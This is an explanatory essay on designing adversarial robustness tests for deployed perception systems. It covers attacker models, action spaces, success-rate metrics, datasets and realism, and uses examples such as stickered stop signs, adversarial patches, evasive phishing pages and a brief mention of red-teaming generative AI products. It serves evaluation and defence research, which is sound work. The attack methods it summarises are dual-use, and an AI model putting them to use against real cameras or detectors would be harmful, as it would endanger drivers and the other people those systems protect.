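# Choosing and Justifying Attack Scenarios and Datasets in Adversarial Tests of Deployed Perception Systems

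## The parts of an adversarial evaluation

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests how a machine-learning system behaves when someone is trying to deceive it. Ordinary testing measures how often the system is right on the inputs it will usually receive, while an adversarial test measures how often it is right on inputs that someone with a goal has chosen or altered. That person may deliberately look for cases that ordinary testing would almost never find. Many adversarial tests concern perception systems. A perception system is the whole chain of sensors, models and later processing that turns camera, radar or other sensor data into detections or labels for a person or machine to act on.

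Before running the test, evaluators have to decide who the attacker is, what the attacker can tamper with, and which images will represent real-world conditions. These decisions can determine the result in advance. A system may look safe because the evaluators assumed a weak attacker, or hopeless because they gave the attacker abilities that nobody at a roadside has.

A car camera that reads traffic signs is a convenient example, partly because the technology is so common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of such a system in at least thirteen.

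### From the sign to the driver

Suppose the car is approaching a stop sign. The camera behind the windscreen turns the light from the scene into a stream of images, perhaps thirty a second. Each image goes to a detector, a neural network that draws boxes around the objects it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. (A classifier has an easier job: it receives a picture already cropped to the sign and only has to pick the label. A good deal of early research attacked classifiers.)

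Detectors make mistakes on single frames, so a driving system normally passes detections through a tracker before acting on them. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design. The tracker predicts where each object it already follows should appear in the next frame, matches the detector's new boxes to those predictions, and corrects its estimate of each object's position and speed. Two thresholds filter out errors. With commonly recommended settings at thirty frames a second, the tracker starts to follow a new object only after 6 frames of steady detection (0.2 seconds) and drops an object only after 60 frames without a match (2 seconds). If the detector loses a tracked stop sign for five frames, the driving decision therefore doesn't change, so success over many frames needs to be treated separately from success on one.

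The last part is the action. In a car with driver assistance, this may only be a symbol on the dashboard. Wang and colleagues found that the three car models with speed-limit recognition that they tested displayed a new limit only as the car passed the sign, because the limit starts to apply there. In a more automated car, the output goes to a planner that brakes or steers.

An attacker can interfere with this chain at several points. The most obvious is the street, where someone can put stickers on a sign or set up a false one. Someone with the right equipment can jam or spoof the sensor. An attacker with access to the car's computer can change the image after the camera captures it. Someone can also tamper with the model's training examples long before the drive, which is called poisoning.

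These entry points need different protection. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research proposals from the American defence research agency, observed that most earlier work had altered digital images already inside the system. It asked for more attention to physical attacks, because a defence that guards only the digital input does not protect against attacks that use a physical sticker.

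### What the attacker makes, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. If *f* is the model, *x* the original image, *y* its correct label and *δ* the attacker's change, an untargeted attack succeeds if *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, meaning that any wrong answer counts. A targeted attack succeeds only if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y\**, where *y\** is one particular wrong answer. In both cases, *δ* must come from a set of permitted changes. This set is the mathematical form of the action space, which is everything the attacker is allowed to do to the input or the scene.

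In early digital work, *δ* was usually a change to every pixel, too faint for a person to see. Such changes do not work on a real street sign, because a camera may not register them, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker cannot control the trees and buildings behind the sign. Physical attacks therefore tend to use an adversarial patch, a visible printed or painted pattern confined to one area.

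The best-known case is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), in which black and white stickers arranged to resemble graffiti caused a classifier to label a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers produced that label in 100% of the images taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cited what appears to be the same result when the agency launched its programme, describing a model "used by a self-driving car" and warning that the car would accelerate through the junction. But Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves, left detectors out of scope, and simulated an autonomous vehicle by driving a car with a camera towards the sign. No vehicle acted on the wrong label, so the experiment showed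 that the stickers could fool the classifier but not how a complete driving system would have responded.

The attacker in that study also had full knowledge of the model. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, calls this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the training data and the settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing of these but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. Grey-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. DARPA's call instead used "black box" for an attacker who can query the system and "blind" for one who cannot.

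An attacker who cannot see inside the target can develop the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker trains or downloads and can fully access. The attacker then tries the attack on the target. If it works there too, it has transferred. Transfer is possible because separately trained models often learn similar boundaries between categories, but it is far from assured. NIST reports that it depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

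Eykholt and colleagues gave two reasons for assuming a white-box attacker when testing a car. They argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of the vehicle's model, and that a defender needs to know what a powerful opponent can do. Wang and colleagues reject the first reason for the cars on sale today, because commercial sign-recognition systems are closed and they know of no method that generally recovers the models inside them. They therefore tested only attacks developed on public surrogate models. Their objection doesn't affect the second reason. A white-box test is a sensible way to look for the worst case, as long as testers don't report its success rate as the chance that an attacker with a printer but no access to the model will fool a car.

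### Counting successes

The usual summary of an adversarial test is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on the recognition of targets in radar images, gives a standard version:

attack success rate = (inputs read correctly without the attack and wrongly with it) ÷ (inputs read correctly without the attack)

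*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defended models, also counts only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model already misclassifies a muddy stop sign, the attack did not cause the error. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks, excludes such inputs so that the model's ordinary errors do not inflate the attack success rate.

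Other work uses all samples as the denominator of the attack success rate. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) does this, as does *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021), which defines untargeted success as the probability that the model gives an attacked scene any label but the true one. Under this definition, a sign that the model would have misread without the attack counts as a success.

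In a hypothetical test, two cameras each view 100 signs, first clean and then altered. If a camera misreads a clean sign, it also misreads the altered version.

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Signs shown | 100 | 100 |
| Read correctly without the attack | 80 | 40 |
| Of those, misread under attack | 60 | 20 |
| Still read correctly under attack | 20 | 20 |
| All misreadings under attack ÷ all signs | 80% | 80% |
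| New misreadings ÷ signs read correctly before | 75% | 50% |
| New misreadings ÷ all signs | 60% | 20% |

The cameras tie if the error rate is the share of all signs misread under attack. If it is instead the share of initially correct readings that the attack made wrong, B looks considerably more robust, even though it misread 60 of 100 signs before the attack. The 40 signs B read correctly may also be the large, sharp, easy ones, in which case the two rates in that row describe different sets of pictures. The last row gives a third rate, the number of readings the attack made wrong divided by the total number of signs.

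All of these figures are correct. Someone whose car depends on the camera cares about total misreadings, and someone studying the attack cares about the damage it added. But comparing a 75% from one paper with an 80% from another can mislead a reader if the papers calculate them differently. Robust accuracy, the share of all inputs that a model still gets right under attack (20% for both cameras), can also mislead because it mixes the effect of the attack with the model's original accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) points out that the success rate equals one minus robust accuracy when the model's accuracy without attack is 100%. For camera A the two differ by five points and for camera B by thirty. The safest practice is to print the accuracy without attack next to whichever rate is reported. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) similarly reports performance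 on clean data, the success rate over correctly classified samples, and the accuracy under attack over all samples.

A success rate also needs a unit. The 84.8% for the stickered stop sign is a share of video frames. Wang and colleagues instead count one attempt per approach to a sign. The attack fails if the car displays the sign when the driver needs to react to it, whatever happened on individual frames. The researchers also drove each car past unaltered signs, three times for each sign type it could read, and every car displayed them every time. The success rate therefore doesn't count missing displays from a system that never worked.

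### Writing the scenario down

An attack scenario must specify, before the test begins, the system under attack, the attacker's goal, knowledge and possible actions, the conditions of use, and what counts as success. If it leaves one out, whoever runs the test will fill it in, usually with whatever is easiest.

GARD, DARPA's four-year programme to build defences against deception, based its evaluations on such scenarios. Its call for proposals gave several reasons for the choice. Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. Even the most principled of them, which trains a model to withstand any change below a certain size, protected only against changes measured in one predetermined way. A sticker, for example, covers a small part of a sign but changes the pixels there enormously, so a guarantee about faint changes to the whole picture doesn't cover it. The call also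 criticised robustness research for relying on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security". A fall in accuracy is easy to compute, but its meaning for security depends on who could cause it and what the system is for.

The results of this approach depend heavily on who writes the scenarios. DARPA seems to have recognised this risk. In its call, it warned that one candidate measure, the gap between a system's accuracy without an attack and its accuracy when defended and under attack, could be gamed with a weak attack. It assigned the writing of the scenarios to a government evaluator and barred any organisation selected to work on defences from also building the test bed.

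DARPA's *GARD* lists the test bed, Armory, among the programme's public tools. Armory's documentation, *Scenarios*, describes each test under the same headings. One entry, dated January 2022, tests the detection of vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in street scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows this test beside the road test of commercial cars.

| Field | Road test (Wang and colleagues) | Simulated street scenes (Armory) |
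|---|---|---|
| Attacked system | Sign recognition in four car models, from camera to dashboard | A detector for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights |
| Attacker's goal | Hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign | Degrade the detector's performance |
| Attacker's knowledge | Nothing about the model inside; public surrogates only | Attacks adapt to any defence; no separate statement of white-box or black-box access |
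| Possible actions | Stickers on the sign | A patch that fills a marked area of the image; colour only, even if the detector also uses depth |
| Conditions of use | Sunny afternoons, 25,000 to 30,000 lux, 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away | Synthetic driving scenes with recorded lighting; the attacker prepares the patch in advance |
| What counts as success | No display when the driver must react | Lower average precision; also missed, phantom and mislabelled objects |

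The goal in the right-hand column, to degrade performance, is too loose, as Armory's own baseline results show. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding the right objects in the right places and penalises it for false detections. With a medium-sized patch and no defence, it fell by half, from 0.48 to 0.24. The share of real objects that the detector missed stayed at 0.39, while the number of phantom objects rose from 1.2 to 12.4 per image. The small and large patches gave much the same pattern. The attack therefore succeeded for someone who wants a car to brake for things that are not there, but was close to useless for someone who wants to hide a pedestrian. Each patch size had only ten test images, so the exact numbers are shaky, but the difference between the effects on the two goals is far too large to be due to rounding.

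The other fields are choices too. In the January 2022 entry, the attacker may change only the colour channels when the detector also receives depth. By October of that year, Armory's *Scenarios* had the attacker change both. This choice determines whether the detector still has depth data that the attacker can't alter.

Armory also includes a few tests that it labels academic, which make a useful contrast. The entry for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, leaves the description blank and gives the whole threat scenario as "White-box attack". One can compute a success rate from that, but it is harder to say who the attacker is or why they would attack.

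### Where the data come from

A source dataset is a collection from which an evaluation draws its examples. It can be used to train the attacked system, to develop the attack, or to provide the test inputs on which the evaluator counts successes.

In the road test, the three come from very different sources. The manufacturers trained their systems on data that outsiders do not have. Wang and colleagues developed the attacks on surrogate models trained on two public collections, Microsoft's COCO for the stop signs and ARTS for the speed limits. The test inputs were physical signs on the roof of a parking structure, seen through the cars' own cameras. If an attack works under those conditions, shared data is unlikely to explain its success.

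Most tests instead use one dataset for all three roles, because downloading a single dataset and reusing it is much easier. In a standard white-box test on CIFAR-10, a public set of small labelled pictures and another of Armory's academic scenarios, the model learns its categories from the training portion. The attacker then computes a separate alteration for each picture in the test portion, and the evaluator scores the attack on those same pictures.

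Partial overlaps are also common. Jia and colleagues tested their attack on trackers with 20 clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive collection. For each clip, their algorithm searched for the fewest frames it had to alter, so they measured success on the same clip they had made the attack for. Armory's scenario for overhead imagery uses the RESISC-45 dataset, which has 700 images in each of 45 categories, and assigns 500 of every 700 to training, 100 to validation and 100 to testing. For black-box attacks, the evaluator is supposed to hold back a model or a dataset as the surrogate. A held-back dataset gives the attacker different images to work from, but a held-back model might not, since it may have been trained on the same 45 categories.

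This is all legitimate. Separate training and test portions stop a model from scoring well by memorising the test pictures. But both portions share the same camera, country, cropping of the signs and list of permitted labels, and an attacker who works from the same collection gets these without any extra work.

In its call, DARPA said that many of the image datasets then in use were too simple to test large defences properly. It wanted collections on the scale of ImageNet, which has more than a million images. Scale turned out to be hard to combine with realism. Armory's development set of street scenes has 165 images, each with a marked area and lighting data so that a patch would look printed rather than pasted.

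The call let applicants choose which compromise to strike but required them to justify it. Teams working on theory had to explain why they had selected particular scenarios, what fundamental properties those scenarios had, and how they related to realistic situations. Teams building defences had to propose source datasets for their early work and explain the choice. Anyone assessing an adversarial test of a deployed perception system can likewise ask why the testers chose those scenarios and data.

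## When an attack scenario is realistic

DARPA wanted applicants to explain how their scenarios related to realistic situations, but people use "realistic" in at least four senses. They may mean that an attack is physically possible, that an attacker has the resources to carry it out, that an attacker would prefer it to other ways of reaching the same goal, or that somebody has seen it happen. An attack can be realistic in one sense and not in another, and a good deal of the disagreement about adversarial testing comes from confusing these senses.

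### Possible, affordable, preferred, observed

Being possible is the easiest requirement for an attack scenario to meet, but some well-studied attacks don't meet it. For example, someone at a roadside can't faintly change every pixel of a passing car's camera image, but they can put stickers on a sign, as Eykholt and colleagues did.

Whether an attacker can carry out an attack depends on skill and working time as well as money. Researchers usually count only queries, the number of times the attacker has to try an input on the target. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to get them past a detector whose workings they could not see. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, but the third-place team submitted first and the winners last, so the winning attack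 may have taken more time. The paper also reviews 88 machine-learning attack papers from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

An attacker who has the resources for an attack may still have no reason to choose it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) discusses altering a medical scan so that a model reports cancer in a healthy patient. This attack is possible and alarming, but an intruder who can reach the hospital's files and change a scan unnoticed could change the patient's written record instead, with much less work.

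Observation is the most demanding test. If someone has carried out an attack for gain, then it was possible, within their means, and preferable to the alternatives they knew about. But an attack can meet all three conditions without having been observed. Raff and colleagues describe how outsiders analyzed Cylance, an antivirus product, and found that it kept a list of features typical of harmless programs. Malware carrying text from that list got through. Anyone could buy the product and malware authors had an obvious motive, so the scenario passes the first three tests. Yet the case is classed as a vulnerability that outsiders reported to the company, and criminals may never have used it. An evaluator who waited for an observed attack would have skipped a test worth running. Nor can anyone observe an attack on a system that is not yet in use.

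### Five action spaces

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is the most influential attempt to base the rules of these tests on what real attackers are free to do. It sorts attackers' options into five action spaces. Two of them involve a perturbation, meaning that the attacker changes an input they did not choose. In the other three, the attacker can build the input from scratch.

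| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that no human can tell it from the original | None that Gilmer and colleagues found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, altered to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a human | A disguised face, shown to a camera while guards watch |
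| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The boxing pirate must show a particular match, while the spammer can write any advertisement that sells the product. Neither has to be subtle. People watching a free stream will put up with cropping or a wide border, and pirates have even filmed a television screen.

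The category often depends on who else is present. Suppose a group of people banned from a building want to get one of their number inside. If guards are watching for odd behaviour, the disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face. If the cameras run unattended, it can look like anything. A command hidden in a television advertisement similarly has to sound innocent only if someone is in the room and the voice assistant does not confirm the order aloud. (If it does reply aloud, the listener will find out anyway.)

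In this scheme, physical limits are separate from limits on what the attacker may attempt. The phone thief may present any face but still has to make one that works in front of a depth sensor. An evaluator of a perception system therefore needs to state both what the attacker may attempt and what the attacker can physically produce.

### The rule of small changes

Most research on defences in 2018 used none of these five spaces exactly. The attacker received an image drawn at random from a dataset and could add a change *δ* as long as

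‖*δ*‖ₚ = (|*δ*₁|ᵖ + |*δ*₂|ᵖ + … + |*δ*ₙ|ᵖ)^(1/*p*) ≤ *ε*

where *δ*₁ to *δ*ₙ are the changes to the individual pixel values and *ε* is the limit. Mathematicians call this measure of size an Lp norm. With *p* = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images. As *p* goes to infinity it becomes the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit caps every pixel separately. Researchers also use "L0", which simply counts the changed pixels. Gilmer and colleagues found this rule in well over fifty papers, usually with an algorithm that searched for the permitted change that would most increase the model's error.

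Limiting an altered image to an Lp distance of *ε* from the original is supposed to restrict attacks to changes people can't see, but it does this badly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but produces a large Lp distance for most images. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original in L2 even though one looks almost untouched and the other is obviously spoiled. Raising *ε* doesn't help, because it admits more of the spoiled images.

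Even a perfect measure of visibility would not show whether any attacker needs an invisible attack. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker would want to deceive and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original, but found none. In many of their cases, an attacker would have preferred to be less noticeable but would still have used a visible change, or a different starting image, if no invisible change worked. Research had treated this preference as a requirement. A person would also need the original for comparison, and a driver approaching a stop sign has no unaltered copy of it.

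Gilmer and colleagues also showed how much testers can miss by following the rule. They tested the best defence then available for MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits. Its designers had built it to withstand an L∞ change of 0.3, and other researchers had failed to break it under that rule. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and the pixels next to it alone but changed the background as much as they liked. People could still read the digits easily, but the defended model got none of them right. They also drew a line across the picture at a random angle, which takes no knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Handwritten digits are a toy problem, but these results are direct evidence that robustness to small changes may not carry over to attacks that are larger and much easier to make.

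An attacker can make even less effort by changing nothing and waiting for an ordinary mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If a model misreads 5% of unaltered signs, an attacker who can choose among a hundred should find about five that it misreads. Many of the defences reviewed in their paper lowered ordinary accuracy, which made this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, objected that the number of errors is often not what matters for security. It also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable, and shared between models. That seems right, so evaluators should report ordinary errors and deliberately found errors separately.

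Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend the small-change rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They concede that the rule is highly limited and does not match real threats perfectly, but value it because it is precise enough to give computable measures, at least in principle. They add that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This inference is fairly safe when the real attacker can also make small digital changes, as someone uploading a picture can. It is less safe at a roadside, where a model could fail the small-change test and still correctly read a sign with stickers on it.

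### The stop sign, premise by premise

Many papers on small input changes justified studying them with the example of a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign.

1. The attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction.
2. Nothing forces the attacker to be subtle.
3. A computed pattern takes effort and expertise and may fail on the car's actual model, while knocking the sign over is easier and needs no machine learning.
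4. The fallen sign always fools the model, in any light and from any angle.
5. Designers must already make cars that cope with missing signs, because wind knocks signs down too.

So the attacker would knock the sign over, and making the sign reader resistant to small changes would add little safety.

The goal in the first premise is a narrow one. Carlini and colleagues note that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, which counts against both attacks equally. Other goals change the comparison. Someone who wants cars to read a false speed limit gains nothing by flattening a stop sign, although they could cause the misreading without machine learning by covering one sign with a picture of another. Someone who wants to embarrass one manufacturer may want only its cars to fail, but a missing sign endangers every driver.

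The second premise is mostly right, but subtlety has some value. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may last longer before anyone detects it. Duration could matter a lot. Imagine a junction that a hundred automated cars cross each day. If a road crew replaces the fallen sign after one day, it affects a hundred cars. If stickers stay up for thirty days and work on only one car in ten, they affect three hundred. (These numbers are invented, but the calculation is one an evaluator can do with local figures on repairs and traffic.)

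It is less clear that stickers give an attacker more deniability. A fallen sign could be blamed on the wind or a careless lorry driver, but a carefully placed pattern passes for graffiti only until someone recognises it, after which it is good evidence of intent. Both considerations are reasons to choose an attack that doesn't arouse suspicion. An altered sign can meet that standard even if people can tell it from a clean one, so neither consideration justifies the rule of small changes.

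The third premise compares the costs of a single attack on a single sign. Designing a pattern is expensive, but reprinting it is cheap, so the difference in cost shrinks with repeated use. An attacker can also copy a published pattern without understanding it. The pattern may still fail on the target, and only tests on real systems, such as Wang and colleagues' tests on commercial cars, can show whether it works.

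Knocking over a stop sign "always works" against the model, because a camera can't read a sign lying face down in the grass, but it hasn't been shown to always work against the car. The car might still stop because it has a map or detects crossing traffic, and then the attack fails. The fifth premise makes this more likely, because a car that safely handles missing signs also handles a sign hidden by stickers. False signs are a different problem, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that they also occur without an attacker, for example when a pedestrian wears a shirt with a road sign printed on it.

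The argument shows that the small-change rule poorly describes how someone at a roadside would act. It is a much weaker reason not to test stickers at all, since the attacker's goal, the time until repair and the ease of copying the attack could each make stickers the better choice. Evaluators can also use the argument to check any scenario quickly, by asking what the attacker would do if they had never heard of machine learning.

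### When a person is also looking

Some attacks have to get past a human as well as a model, which can remove the reason for using them. One proposed attack alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. But people can review the photographs, and a driver who receives the wrong ticket can contest it, which would prompt the human check the attacker wanted to avoid. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the attacker would rather make the plate unreadable to everyone, with a reflective spray or fake mud. They make a similar point about cheques altered to fool a cash machine. A bank teller can reverse the transaction if it doesn't match the captured image, so ordinary forgery may work better.

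Researchers have designed glasses that make a face recognition system identify the wearer as someone else. At a checkpoint with a guard, however, an attacker would prefer a good mask, because the guard may compare the face with the matched photograph. Raff and colleagues discuss a patterned sticker worn on a hat to avoid recognition. It worked much less well on recognition models other than the one it was made for. Worse, anyone nearby can see from the strange printed sticker on the forehead that the wearer is hiding something.

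So an evaluator needs to know what the human is doing. If a guard only watches for odd behaviour, the attack has to look normal, but if the guard checks the model's answer, the attack has to deceive the guard too. In that second case, the success rate against the model alone is weak evidence of whether the attacker gets in. Researchers can measure how people respond directly. For phishing, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) set out to examine how users perceive altered pages that get past a detector, reasoning that such attacks matter in practice only if they also deceive people.

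### Reasons to test an attack that nobody would use

So far we have assumed that the purpose of a test is security. Carlini and colleagues list three common motives for this kind of research, and only one is defence against a real adversary.

Another motive for adversarial testing is to find a system's worst case, whether or not anyone intends harm. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a single failure, so the system would almost certainly look perfect. An adversarial search looks for the failure deliberately. If a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance won't produce a failure either. Finding a failure is weaker evidence that one will happen by chance, because it may be too contrived to occur on a real road. For this motive, the permitted changes need to cover the conditions that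 the system will meet, even if knocking over the sign would be easier.

The remaining motive is to measure progress towards human abilities. Models can match people on ordinary images and then drop to the level of guessing after changes that would not trouble a person at all. This gap is scientifically interesting even if no criminal ever exploits it. Gilmer and colleagues have no quarrel with such work. They object when researchers present it as security research without describing a plausible attacker. (Goodfellow is an author of both papers, so the two camps are not as far apart as they might seem.)

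Even when security is the motive, resistance to attack may cost more than it saves. Raff and colleagues give a simple break-even calculation. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy that a hardened model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the hardened model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. Leave out the cost of training. If all errors cost the same, hardening is worthwhile only when

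*z* < *pA*

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the hardened model must stay above 94.05% accuracy for hardening to be worthwhile. This threshold relies heavily on the assumption that all errors are equally harmful. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, hardening can lower accuracy by about 8.7 percentage points and still break even. When attacks are rare, the acceptable loss depends roughly on their frequency multiplied by how much more harmful their errors are. An evaluator of a car's sign reader would expect the frequency to be tiny and the harm to be large, and should write down an estimate of each.

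### Does practice against unrealistic attacks help?

The big advantage of unrealistic attacks is that computers can generate them quickly. If training a model on them also made it resistant to realistic attacks, their lack of realism would hardly matter. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) tested this on seven datasets in three domains: text classification, the detection of traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and the detection of Windows malware. None of the domains involved images.

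In each domain, researchers trained one version of the model normally, one with unrealistic attacks added to its training, and one with realistic attacks added. They attacked all three versions with a realistic method. For text, the unrealistic method swapped characters inside words, and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. A spelling checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful character attacks but only 7.3% of the synonym attacks. For botnet traffic, the unrealistic method changed the numbers describing the traffic regardless of whether real traffic could produce them, while the realistic one kept the numbers consistent with one another. For malware, the realistic method altered actual program files and ran them to check that they still worked. This took about 45 seconds per example, more than 20,000 times as long as the fastest unrealistic method.

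The table gives the share of realistically attacked inputs that each model still classified correctly.

| Test | Normal training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Text: news topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
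| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples therefore worked as well as training on realistic ones for botnets, but it was only somewhat useful for text and practically useless for malware. The malware figure is for the fastest method. Two other methods, one of which followed some of the rules that real files must follow, did slightly worse than normal training. Quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples for text and malware brought no lasting improvement.

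Their explanation is that the two kinds of attack must push inputs in similar directions and about equally far. Both attacks did so in the botnet tests, where they relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. In the malware test, the directions differed and the realistic attack moved the inputs far more. For text, similar directions were not enough, because the character attacks pointed almost the same way as the synonym attacks but covered a smaller range of cases. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers fitted it to three domains after seeing the results.

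The right-hand column's results for botnets and malware are also somewhat inflated, because the model was tested on the same attack method it had trained on. Only the text experiments also included a realistic attack that was new to the model. Training on synonym attacks still did better against that attack, scoring 27.5% to 19.6% on film reviews.

Quoting any of these percentages for a camera would be a mistake. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe image attacks as changes to independent pixels, with no domain rules to break. That description fits a digital file, but ink, light and viewing angle constrain a printed sticker. Only tests on sign readers can show whether training on low-compute digital attacks prepares them for stickers, and the experiment with handwritten digits gives reason to expect poor results.

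### What real attackers do

A large share of attack research depends on gradients, which are calculated from inside a model and show which small changes to an input would affect the output most. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients," Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

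They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system looks for phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not classify about 9,000 pages with confidence, so human experts had to decide. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small group of the others and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party catalogue that reproduces the counts, the most common tricks were a restyled company name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and a cropped one (20). The pages evaded one model, but according to the catalogue, other parts of the company's system caught them.

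This is good evidence that simple tricks work and that criminals use them, but weaker evidence that criminals use nothing else. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so the experts would never have seen a malicious page that it classified as benign with high confidence. Incident databases have a similar gap, since the victim of a well-made adversarial example may see only an unexplained mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues seem aware of this, as they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

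*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could access, such as training data, inputs and model outputs. All six of the attack types studied, including adversarial examples, were feasible in at least some cases. But research often assumed attackers could do more than they can in practice, for example by allowing them too many queries. Companies tended either to let outsiders query a model and see its outputs or to give them no access at all. The paper also cites earlier reports of evasion attacks in the wild. The survey recruited participants largely through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online AI communities, and it does not show how often anyone abuses the access they described.

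More recent work mostly agrees that simple methods are often enough. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of authorised attacks on AI products, reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods and sometimes better. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, say that an intruder who already has access to the computers will often find it more practical to attack the surrounding software or data than to compute a deceptive input. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it shows that the claim is still current but adds no new search for cases.

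Gradient-based tests can still be useful when criminals don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes, keeps whichever works best and repeats. This attacker might reach much the same input as a gradient method, but more slowly. The evaluator can use the gradient method to find the weakness quickly, then assess whether the attacker has enough tries to find it by random search.

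Almost all of this evidence comes from websites, spam, malware and chatbots, where attackers can try thousands of times at little cost and earn money when they succeed. Someone attacking a camera from the roadside gets few attempts and has no obvious way to profit. The phishing data is therefore a poor guide to how often people will attack cameras, though it is still a decent guide to what they would try first. For a system that reads road signs, the equivalents of a blurred or cropped logo are a bag over the sign, a smear of mud, or a picture of a different sign.

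## Deriving a scenario from the sensor, the scene and the attacker's access

A bag over a road sign hides it from any ordinary camera, because the camera records visible light and the bag blocks that light. This is true whichever neural network reads the sign. It follows from a fundamental property, meaning a fact about the sensor, the scene, the decision process or the attacker's access that holds whichever attack algorithm is used. An evaluator who can answer DARPA's question about fundamental properties can derive a scenario from the system being tested instead of borrowing one from an earlier paper.

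### Why earlier use is a weak justification

Evaluators often justify a scenario by citing earlier papers that used it. Readers can compare two defences more easily if both faced the same test, but precedent shows only that other people used the scenario, perhaps because the data were free or because they were following a precedent themselves.

Choosing a scenario to suit a particular attack algorithm is a little better, but the choice soon goes out of date. Researchers published thousands of papers on adversarial attacks between 2013 and 2020, so a scenario chosen for this year's best attack may be irrelevant once next year's appears. But a car may keep the same camera for its whole life, and stop signs hardly change. A scenario chosen because the camera sees the sign for about four seconds from a steadily shrinking distance therefore stays relevant until someone changes the camera or the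 road.

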